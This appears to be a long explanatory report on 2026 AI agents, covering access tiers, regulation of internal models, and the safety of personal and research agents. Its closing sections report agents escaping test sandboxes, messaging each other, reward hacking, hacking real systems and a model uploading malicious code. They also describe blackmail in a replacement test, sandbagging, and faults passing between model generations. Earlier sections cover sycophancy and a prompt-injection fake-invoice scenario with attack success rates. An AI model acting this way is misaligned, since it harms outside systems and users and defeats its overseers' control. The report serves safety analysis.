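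According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, which is unfortunate because it may be the most important one in the assessment.

In July 2025, *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, recorded a split among experts at a CSET workshop. Some saw AI's use in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. If METR's estimate is roughly right, the second view has become much harder to defend, because few ordinary programming tools are likely to have come close to doubling a field's pace within a year.

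### Freelance projects and a shop

AI developers are better placed than other users to automate their work, because their staff know the models better than anyone, much of the work is code, and they can rebuild their tools around the agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so these agents do not yet make expertise unnecessary.

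Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to test whether AI agents could complete freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An attempt succeeds if its result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

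Fable would still disappoint clients on most projects, but agents are now worth trying first, at least for clients who can recognize good work. Suppose a project takes a freelancer 20 hours and checking the AI's version takes one. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying AI first would waste time, because the client would spend an hour checking to save half an hour on average. At 41.3%, trying AI first would cut the average human work per project from 20 hours to less than 13, including checking.

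Running a business requires sensible decisions over months, whereas a freelance project ends when the client accepts it. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs tested whether Claude could do this by having it run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Claude lost money in the first trial. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let customers talk it into discounts.

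In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had better tools and stricter procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money, though employees could still persuade the agents to consider very bad deals. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so a current agent would probably do better.

Claude was a poor shopkeeper, and Anthropic suspected that its training to be helpful was part of the reason. A personal agent works for the person talking to it, so it should usually do what that person asks. An agent that runs a shop works for the shop's owner but talks mostly to customers, and it has to be willing to refuse their requests.

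## Who gets to use the strongest models, and when?

Developers usually let their own staff use a new model first, then selected or paying customers, and then everyone else. Both Anthropic and Meta do this, even though Meta promises superintelligence for everyone. The strategies differ more in how developers decide who gets access sooner. Access to the strongest software and research models depends largely on whether the developer trusts the user with dangerous abilities, while access to personal agents depends mostly on what the user pays.

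### Why a developer's own staff go first

A developer could release a new model immediately and still use it in its own research. Delaying the release only makes sense if releasing early has disadvantages.

Releasing a model to the public takes more preparation than using it internally, because a public model needs defenses against millions of strangers, while employees are few and the developer knows who they are. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Staff may also let a model read private code, change experimental programs and start training runs. This internal version is ready sooner and is more useful for research than the public version would be.

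Serving the public also takes far more chips than serving employees. If 3,000 employees each use a hundred times as much computing power as an ordinary customer, their total use equals that of 300,000 customers. A developer can supply that much long before it can supply enough for 30 million customers.

Releasing a model also helps rivals, who can use it in their research or train their own models on its answers. If the developer keeps the model internal for a while, the model speeds up only that developer's research.

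A developer that holds back a model loses sales, and holding it back achieves less once competitors sell something similar. Releasing it first to selected organizations is a useful intermediate step because they are few enough to check and supply, and they will pay high prices. If the model is good at breaking into computers, these organizations can also use it to fix important software before attackers get an equally capable model.

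### One model under two names

Anthropic followed this order with its Mythos models in 2026. On April 7, it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describing the model's abilities and safety tests. According to *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE, a policy center at the University of Maryland, Anthropic did not intend to release the model to the public because it was so good at cyberattacks. Instead, Anthropic shared it through a program called Project Glasswing. About 150 organizations received it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

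Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released a similarly capable model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. In Anthropic's own tests, the model beat competitors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

The two versions share the same weights. With Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. If they find one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of early sessions. Anthropic made the classifiers cautious, so a biology teacher preparing a lesson may often get the weaker model. A programmer fixing an online shop should rarely notice a difference.

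| User in June 2026 | Access | Remaining limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General public | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 handles requests about hacking and most requests about biology and chemistry |
| Cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers | Mythos 5 | Anthropic lifts the hacking safeguards |
| Selected biology researchers (planned) | The same model without the biology and chemistry safeguards | The hacking safeguards stay |

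Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would reliably defeat the classifiers, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

Price and computing capacity also affected access. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, less than half what the first organizations had paid for roughly comparable abilities in Mythos Preview. It planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough capacity.

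Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a later pair of models, launched together in November at the lower prices of $8 and $40. Anyone can use Fable, and organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Vetted customers no longer had a head start over the public, but they still had access to abilities that the public did not.

### Free versions, an auction and open weights

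Muse was free for most uses from launch, so millions of people got a personal agent without any vetting. But they got a version of Spark, and Meta plans to offer its stronger Wonder models to paying subscribers first.

Zuckerberg plans to auction computing power to people who want more than the free allowance. In his essay for Meta, he wrote that the auction would direct computing power to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". He doesn't give the auction's rules, but in one common design every winner pays the highest losing bid. Suppose Meta has 100 hours of computing to sell. A company wants 60 hours and offers up to $10 an hour, a freelancer wants 40 at $3, and a student wants 20 at $1. The company and the freelancer win, and both pay the student's bid of $1 an hour.

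Now suppose a second company wants 40 hours at $8 an hour. The two companies take all 100 hours at $3 an hour, and the freelancer gets nothing. Both companies still pay well below what they were willing to pay. But bids depend on how much people can spend as well as how much they value the computing. Institutions could outbid individuals whenever chips are scarce, which would undermine Zuckerberg's aim of giving individuals more power. The size of the free allowance may therefore matter more to most families than the auction.

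OpenAI first offered Dots to subscribers on its more expensive plans, then about nine weeks later to those paying $20 a month. The more than a billion people who use ChatGPT for free had to keep waiting. The public waited about as long for Fable 5 after Mythos Preview, but Dots run on a model that OpenAI had already announced, so the cost of running agents around the clock is a more likely reason for the wait than the danger of the model.

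Releasing open weights gives people the most access, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". He promised only "some", so Meta could still keep its best models closed, as it did with Muse Spark.

Other developers' open-weight models already limit how long a restriction can work. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. If the cyber gap applies to Mythos Preview, Glasswing gave defenders until roughly October or November.

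Zuckerberg argues that wide access makes software safer because more people can find and repair its flaws. But in one experiment, Epoch's researchers used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to study repairs that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned these repairs into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If attackers can learn from each repair before users install it, finding flaws faster doesn't help much unless defenders also deliver updates faster.

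### How far ahead are internal models?

The delay between internal and public use has varied a lot. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. The paper also cites a METR report covering February and March 2026, which estimated that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average.

Zuckerberg calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" in such a competitive industry. A lead of the same length also matters more as progress speeds up. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, it makes as much progress in two months as it used to make in four.

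Some models may never reach the public. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release. Its staff use Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

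The size of Model 2's lead depends on the test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that the model is only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of ability, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have specialized Model 2 for internal work and left out some general skills. If so, the general index understates its advantage in AI research, where an internal model can do the most to speed up the development of its successors.

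He also thinks Anthropic may consider Model 2 too dangerous to release, or may worry that releasing it would speed up its rivals. Anthropic admits that its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements, so its own estimate of the gap is uncertain.

It is unclear whether Meta also keeps a stronger model for itself. Its safety framework has a category for models "exclusively available to Meta personnel", as Pistillo points out, but that doesn't mean one exists. Zuckerberg has written that the "most dangerous scenario" would be leading labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. He also wants Meta to spend some of its computing power on AI that improves itself. Meta would almost certainly use such a system internally first, and Zuckerberg has not promised to release every version.

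### The US government's early access

In June 2026, a Trump administration executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly rejects any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

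Fable 5 became unavailable after Anthropic's customers had used it for three days. It returned on July 1, after the two weeks in which Anthropic had planned to include it in subscriptions at no extra cost. The risk of losing a new product this way gives developers a strong reason to show it to officials before release, even if the law doesn't require it. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November, so outsiders can't easily judge how officials decide.

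Zuckerberg wants the government to get models even earlier. He proposes that developers share intermediate versions during training and lend engineers to the government, so that it can protect critical systems without delaying the public release. He accepts that the government might have "some period of advantage" with new models. So even under his plan for mass access, Meta's staff and the government would use a model before the public.

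If officials' early access depends on a release date, the developer can use the model before they do. If staff start using a model two months before its release and officials get it 30 days before, staff will already have used it for a month. A model like Model 2 has no release date, so officials' 30 days of access would never begin.

### Does the law cover models that stay inside the company?

Product law mostly applies when a company offers something to customers. Pistillo finds good arguments that the EU's AI Act often covers internal deployment too, but he considers the question open.

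Suppose a Californian developer gives a new coding agent to its staff, including a team in Paris. The EU AI Act seems to cover the Paris team, because it applies to companies that put an AI system "into service" in the EU, which includes supplying it "for own use". The Act's rules for general-purpose models are narrower, applying only when a company places a model on the market. But according to one of the Act's explanatory recitals, a developer also does this when it builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the bare model is outside the Act during testing but falls under it once the Paris staff use it as a coding agent.

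Pistillo argues that the Act could still apply to a developer that kept the agent in California if its European staff used the agent's research results.

The developer could claim an exemption for systems built and used solely for scientific research, though Kwon and Casper argue that this shouldn't cover work on commercial models. The same recital exempts models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product and don't affect people's rights. A developer whose agent writes most of the code for its next commercial model would have difficulty arguing that the agent isn't essential, but no court has ruled on this.

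California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to assess the risk of a catastrophe from internal use of their models and to send regulators confidential summaries of these assessments every quarter. Developers must also review their assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.

Kwon and Casper identify two further gaps. One is that staff can keep changing an internal model, while the rules are written for a fixed product. If a developer assesses a model in January and then adds training and tools every day, the model may have very different abilities by March. Each change may still be too small to require a new disclosure under the developer's own criteria.

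The other gap is that regulators depend on what developers tell them. Internal models don't get the complaints, outside tests and press coverage that public models do. A federal bill from September 2025 would let officials request code, training data and weights, but they couldn't request them for a model they didn't know existed. US nuclear regulators, by contrast, have inspectors on site.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report how their internal models compare with public ones, what share of the company's internal computing goes to the internal models, how long these models work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would also report who has access to the models, which uses they prohibit and how they have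 tested their safeguards.

The proposal covers any model that a developer uses internally for sensitive work, even if customers can use it too, so it would cover Mythos 5 as well as Model 2. Developers would publish summaries and give sensitive details privately to regulators or trusted outsiders. They would report test scores after every major internal update, and at least every 90 days.

Charnock and colleagues would let developers privately report how much of their computing power goes to internal research, because rivals might feel pressure to follow if they learned of a large shift. Anthropic already answered some of the group's questions in its August report, and Mowshowitz noted that it disclosed much of that report's information voluntarily. A less open developer could use its own equivalent of Model 2 for months before outsiders learned of it.

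## What safety problems come with a personal agent for everyone?

A fault affecting one in a thousand of Muse's first 10 million users would have reached about 10,000 people. A personal agent can harm users through what it tells them, especially if they rely on it for company or advice, and through what it does with their email, money and private information.

Most evidence about harmful conversations comes from chatbots, because personal agents are too new for long studies. Agents may make these problems worse, since they remember more about their users and can start conversations.

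### Sycophancy

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

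Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the update was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it.

Suppose a parent with six months of savings asks whether to quit her job and open a restaurant, and raters compare an enthusiastic answer with one warning that the money will probably run out. If 60% of them prefer the enthusiastic answer, the usual formula for converting preferences into reward scores rates it about 0.4 higher, and training makes enthusiastic answers more likely for everyone who asks a similar question. A personal agent can also start looking for premises immediately, while a chatbot leaves that step to the parent.

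Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) compares how several models respond when they should disagree with the user, for example because a plan has a flaw, and when they should not.

| Model | Wrongly went along with the user | Wrongly pushed back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.4% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 11.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 49.2% | 13.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.0 | 57.9% | 10.7% |
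| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.6% | 6.7% |

Meta deliberately chose difficult cases and counted trivial flattery the same as dangerous agreement, so these rates don't show how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary conversations. Developers have also released newer models since. But the table shows why sycophancy is hard to remove. Claude went along with users least but also objected most often when it shouldn't have, which would annoy people. Some improvement is possible without more unwarranted objections, since GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Muse Spark 1.1 on both measures.

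A developer can also reduce sycophancy without retraining the model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, reports a sycophancy rate of 62.9% for the first Muse Spark on its own and 50.1% for the same model inside the Meta AI assistant. The assistant was tested in a mode that reasons for longer and has extra instructions and safeguards.

### Emotional dependence

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI report a randomized trial of how chatbots affect people's social lives. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to conversations about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.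 This made nine groups of about 109 people. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

In every group, people who used the chatbot for longer each day tended to end up lonelier, depend on it more, and spend less time with other people. Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People who discussed personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

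The researchers randomized the voice and the topics but let people choose how long to talk, so long conversations may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked for longer. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one. Participants averaged only a little over five minutes of use a day, much less than someone might spend with an agent that runs her household.

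Muse has several features that could encourage attachment. Axios reported that it works like a text thread with another person, and that users can name it, give it an avatar and adjust how it communicates. It also makes suggestions unprompted. These features make an agent easier to use, so a developer has good reasons to include them even if it doesn't want people to become dependent. A useful trial would randomly vary how often the agent starts a conversation and measure how much time its users spend with other people.

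### Distress and self-harm

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these groups were about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. If the rates have stayed the same, the figures for today's 1.2 billion users are 1.8 million and 840,000.

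ChatGPT did not necessarily cause these people's distress. Any service with a billion users will reach many people in a crisis, and some of them may find it easier to confide in a machine. But even if ChatGPT responded well to 99% of the 1.8 million, it would still respond badly to 18,000 people every week.

OpenAI said that its updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. In August 2025, it had admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which is a particular concern for a personal agent whose user may talk to it every day for years. Meta said in its April report that it tested Meta AI against its content policies, but the report gives no figures, so outsiders can't make a similar estimate for Meta.

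Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states sued on October 14. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. More than a dozen private suits over alleged harms are also under way.

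OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. Protections for children would not help the adults whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly encouraged, though OpenAI has other safeguards for adults.

A personal agent that reads its user's messages and health data might notice a crisis sooner than a chatbot could. Its developer would have to decide whether the agent may tell anyone, and a mistake either way could do serious harm.

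### From a hostile email to an unwanted payment

Prompt injection is most dangerous when an agent can read text from strangers, access private information and act without asking. Meta illustrates this combination with an email assistant. Removing any one of these abilities would prevent many attacks, but an agent that pays bills has to read the bills, access the account and send the money.

Suppose a parent asks her agent to pay the household's small bills. An attacker emails her what looks like an $85 invoice from the children's swimming club, with text telling AI systems that she has already approved the payment. The agent finds the email while searching for bills, mistakes the attacker's text for an instruction, and requests a payment to the attacker's account.

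The model itself may resist attacks. For Meta's July report, the security company GraySwan tried to trick several models with strong, automated attacks. This table shows how often at least one attack on a target succeeded.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 9.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.3% | 3.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 6.5% | 30.8% |
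| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0% | 9.4% | 45.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.0 | 6.1% | 31.8% | 66.6% |

Muse Spark 1.1 did far better than its predecessor, but emails cost little to send and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 26% of the time, which is close to the measured figure. An attacker could also send one email to each of 10 million users, which would trick about 30,000 agents at this rate.

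That estimate doesn't account for the defenses around the model, because GraySwan's test did not include them. Muse can't send anything to the internet without approval from Sentinel, a separate system on the same virtual machine. Sentinel can allow the payment, block it or ask the user. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorizes the action and asks the user if it finds none. Muse also never receives passwords or real card details, so a successful attacker could take one payment but not steal the card number to use later.

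Sentinel can confirm that the parent has authorized a kind of payment, but she may not want this one. If she has let Muse pay any bill under $100, the fake invoice may fit the rule. If she has to approve the payment herself, she sees a plausible payment to a swimming club and may tap "approve" without thinking. Meta's executives told Axios that they worry about this, and Muse lets lower-risk tasks proceed without a new request if the user has already authorized them. With fewer requests, people are more likely to read each one, but more actions go through unchecked.

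If Sentinel and careful users stopped 99% of the 30,000 attacks, about 300 would still succeed. At $85 each, the attacker would make $25,500 from one round of emails.

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* calls prompt injection "common and dangerous". When a dot does background research, its tools are read-only, so the fake invoice would not lead to a payment. But when the parent asks her dot to pay the bills, it needs a tool that can spend money, and it still has to read the inbox.

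Like coding agents, personal agents that write programs may also follow malicious instructions hidden in documentation. In another of Meta's tests, an attacker planted instructions in documentation that a coding agent would normally read, to make the agent send out a secret key. The attack worked on Muse Spark 1.1 in 24.2% of cases on the first attempt and 68.2% within five attempts. It worked much less often on Claude Opus 4.8, at 1.5% and 8.3%. Muse may need to read such documentation when it sets up its own connection to an unfamiliar service. Meta advises developers to isolate the agent's workspace and strictly limit its tools, as Meta has tried to do with Muse.

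### Mistakes and private information

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Meta's Summer Yue, the contact named in the April safety report, gave the personal agent OpenClaw access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac, according to Axios. If an AI safety expert can't always prevent such a mistake, ordinary users will probably have more trouble.

Mistaken purchases are easier to fix. The payment service that Meta uses for Muse offers no-fee returns on eligible purchases, though this may not help with a non-refundable flight. But if 10 million people each made one purchase a week through an agent, and it got one in a thousand wrong, it would make 10,000 mistakes a week. An agent can also cause trouble by doing exactly what its user asked. For example, the restaurant booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

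Asking for permission works only if the agent recognizes when it is needed. Meta tested this by putting agents in workspaces with hidden dangers, including unauthorized transactions and private data they could leak. Muse Spark 1.1 noticed the danger in about 90% of runs, and when it did, it almost always avoided the harmful action. Models that did badly mostly failed to notice the danger. Improving how well agents recognize risk may therefore prevent more mistakes than stricter rules about what to do once they notice it.

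To protect privacy, an agent also has to judge which facts to share. A florist needs the parent's address but not her diagnosis. Meta's April report used the CIMemories test, which checks whether a model shares remembered facts only where appropriate. Over repeated trials, the first Muse Spark disclosed 78.3% of personal facts in at least one inappropriate context. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly worse at 82.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed 24.9% and GPT-5.4 disclosed 5.1%. Muse Spark and Claude were better at including facts the task needed, so part of the difference is a tradeoff between sharing too much and sharing too little.

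These results only partly support Zuckerberg's claim that companies focused on coding agents often neglect discretion. Claude did poorly, but GPT-5.4 did far better than Meta's model. Meta has since trained newer versions of its model for Muse, and these may be more discreet.

Users also have to trust the developer. Muse and Dots can access emails, logins and calendars (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations or the data on a user's virtual machine with its advertising systems. Its policies forbid looking inside the virtual machines, but a Meta vice-president acknowledged that the company technically could, according to SiliconANGLE.

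Meta plans a confidential version of Muse, encrypted with a key that only the user holds. That would protect people from Meta and from anyone who broke into its systems. It could also make harmful conversations and successful attacks harder for Meta to detect, unless the safeguards on the user's machine report them.

### Do users and courts give developers enough reason to be careful?

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Zuckerberg replied on X that each developer should set its own pace, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He argued that people won't want agents misaligned with them, and that developers face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote (quoted in Kitson, *Meta chief pushes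 back on AI slowdown calls*, 2026). If he is right, a company with billions of users has the most reason to make its agents safe.

Users do punish faults they notice. Few people would keep an agent that bought the wrong groceries every week, and public complaints helped end the GPT-4o update within days. But users in OpenAI's earlier trial had liked that version. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company soon brought the older model back for subscribers. The protest shows how attached people can become to a model, but it doesn't prove that they wanted flattery, since they got the corrected version back and many may have preferred its style.

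Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest sycophancy rate in Meta's July test, yet Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users a few months later. Google can promote the app through its other products, and few people know how their assistant scores on such tests. Anthropic, which sells mostly to organizations, had the lowest rate. A customer who pays for correct work has more reason to want an assistant that disagrees than someone looking for encouragement, though comparing four developers gives only weak evidence of this.

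Some faults are hard even for experts to see. Apollo Research found that the first Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any other model it had examined. In one of Meta's tests of Spark 1.1, an agent could avoid being replaced only by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing someone. The model took a harmful action in 0.3% of the cases where its output mentioned suspecting a test, and in 4.1% of the others. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and the situation was artificial. But if testers can't be sure how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, a family can't find out from everyday tasks such as shopping.

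In the same post, Zuckerberg endorsed independent evaluators and said that Meta already uses them. His endorsement is sensible, but it implies that customers can't find every fault themselves.

People also have little reason to stop using an agent that harms someone else for their benefit. Meta says Muse can negotiate for its users and help them sell a car for more, and a seller might be happy if her agent hid a fault from the buyer. Meta tests for this sort of behavior and found that Spark 1.1 helped users deceive other people in only 0.1% of cases, or 1.0% under sustained pressure. Meta must have trained the model to avoid this for reasons other than users' wishes, perhaps the company's reputation, its principles or the risk of lawsuits.

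Developers can be held liable for harm, but the process is slow. Kitson reports that in August 2026, Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram, the latter available since 2010, to be addictive to children. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, adds that four states were seeking $1.4 trillion in penalties from Meta over related failures. Such sums should worry any developer, but they didn't prevent the alleged harm. AI cases have started sooner. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 sued OpenAI that August.

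The incentive also depends on how many injured people win in court. Suppose a feature that makes an agent more engaging earns $1 a year from each of a billion users and seriously harms 10,000 of them. If courts award $1 million to each person who wins, the company loses money on the feature only if more than one in ten wins. Many people will never sue, because they can't prove that an agent made them lonelier or more deluded. No company could pay for the damage from the worst disasters. Platformer also objects that Zuckerberg's August essay doesn't explain how he would handle irreversible harms, such as an engineered pandemic.

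Zuckerberg's best evidence is that Meta delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The Spark models did become much more resistant to attacks in 2026. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, the success rate of single attacks in GraySwan's test fell by a factor of 20. But the sycophancy rate fell by only about 15%. This is what one would expect if companies lose many more customers when their agents let money be stolen than when they flatter users.

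Sycophancy may be harder to fix. But in Meta's tests, the sycophancy rate of Anthropic's models fell from 51.9% for Opus 4.6 to 32.4% for Opus 4.8, so a developer willing to accept more unwanted disagreement could have made a larger improvement.

Zuckerberg's argument applies least to agents that a developer uses only in its own research. These agents have no customers who could leave, and people outside the company may never learn enough to sue. Employees will complain about a coding agent that breaks their experiments, but they may tolerate one that takes risks if it helps them finish the next model sooner.

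## What safety problems come with AI that does its developer's research?

If a coding agent cheats on a software test for an online shop, the shop is left with a bug. If it cheats while testing its developer's next model, the developer may miss a fault in that model and then use that model to help build the one after it. A personal agent can harm far more people directly, but it has little effect on the model that replaces it.

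### How a fault could pass from one model to the next

Suppose model A has learned to fake a result when it can't solve a task. The developer doesn't notice, because A behaves well whenever its input looks like a test. The developer then puts thousands of copies of A to work on model B. Some of them write B's practice tasks and score its attempts. They accept answers that only look right, so B learns to fake results too. Other copies run B's safety tests and report nothing unusual. B is more capable than A, so it fakes results more convincingly, and the developer gives it more responsibility in developing model C.

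Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle", and it can happen without A planning it. But a model could also deliberately pass its goals on to its successor, for example by tampering with training data or slowing down research on misalignment.

Developers have already observed some of these steps, while others are conjecture.

| Step | Evidence by late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A model acts in ways its developer did not intend | Observed, most seriously in that year's break-ins |
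| The developer's tests miss the fault | Observed at Anthropic, whose tests before release gave no warning of how Claude Mythos 5 would behave |
| The model helps train and test other models | Observed; agents produce training data, supply rewards and analyze test results |
| The fault passes to a successor through this work | Conjecture |
| The fault grows over generations until people lose control | Conjecture |

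Standard alignment tests can fail to detect a misaligned model. In an experiment cited by Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately trained such a model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, and the tests did not distinguish it from the company's real products. There is less evidence of sabotage. OpenAI has published a report on covert underperformance in safety research tasks, so a mild form may already have occurred, though underperforming on a task is very different from reshaping a successor model.

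If models do pass faults on to their successors, those faults could become more common or rarer. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000. If the rate doubles with each generation, it reaches about one in ten after ten generations. If it halves each time, it falls to about one in ten million. Anthropic thinks rare faults could compound as models build their successors, but that the models could also find ways to align AI that people haven't thought of. It says this is one of the things it is least certain about.

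### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, on computers it had tried to isolate from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never meant to release. OpenAI had set up the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages and began sharing discoveries and dividing the work. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

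The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but some kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

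One agent paused, reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Other agents refused to take part. Of the year's incidents, this probably came closest to misalignment spreading from one agent to another, though it spread between agents working at the same time, not to a successor.

OpenAI concluded that one of the main causes of the incident was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in unintended ways. Complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training had reinforced them. The company called the incident a "warning shot".

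After searching 141,006 of its own test runs, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. In each case, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

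The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped once it realized its mistake. Mythos 5 went furthest, uploading a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials it obtained there to get into the company's database.

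In July, Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had changed its mind by September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and added stronger hints that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed biased reasoning, in which the model explained away inconvenient evidence, and recklessness in pursuing its task. It also found that the research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

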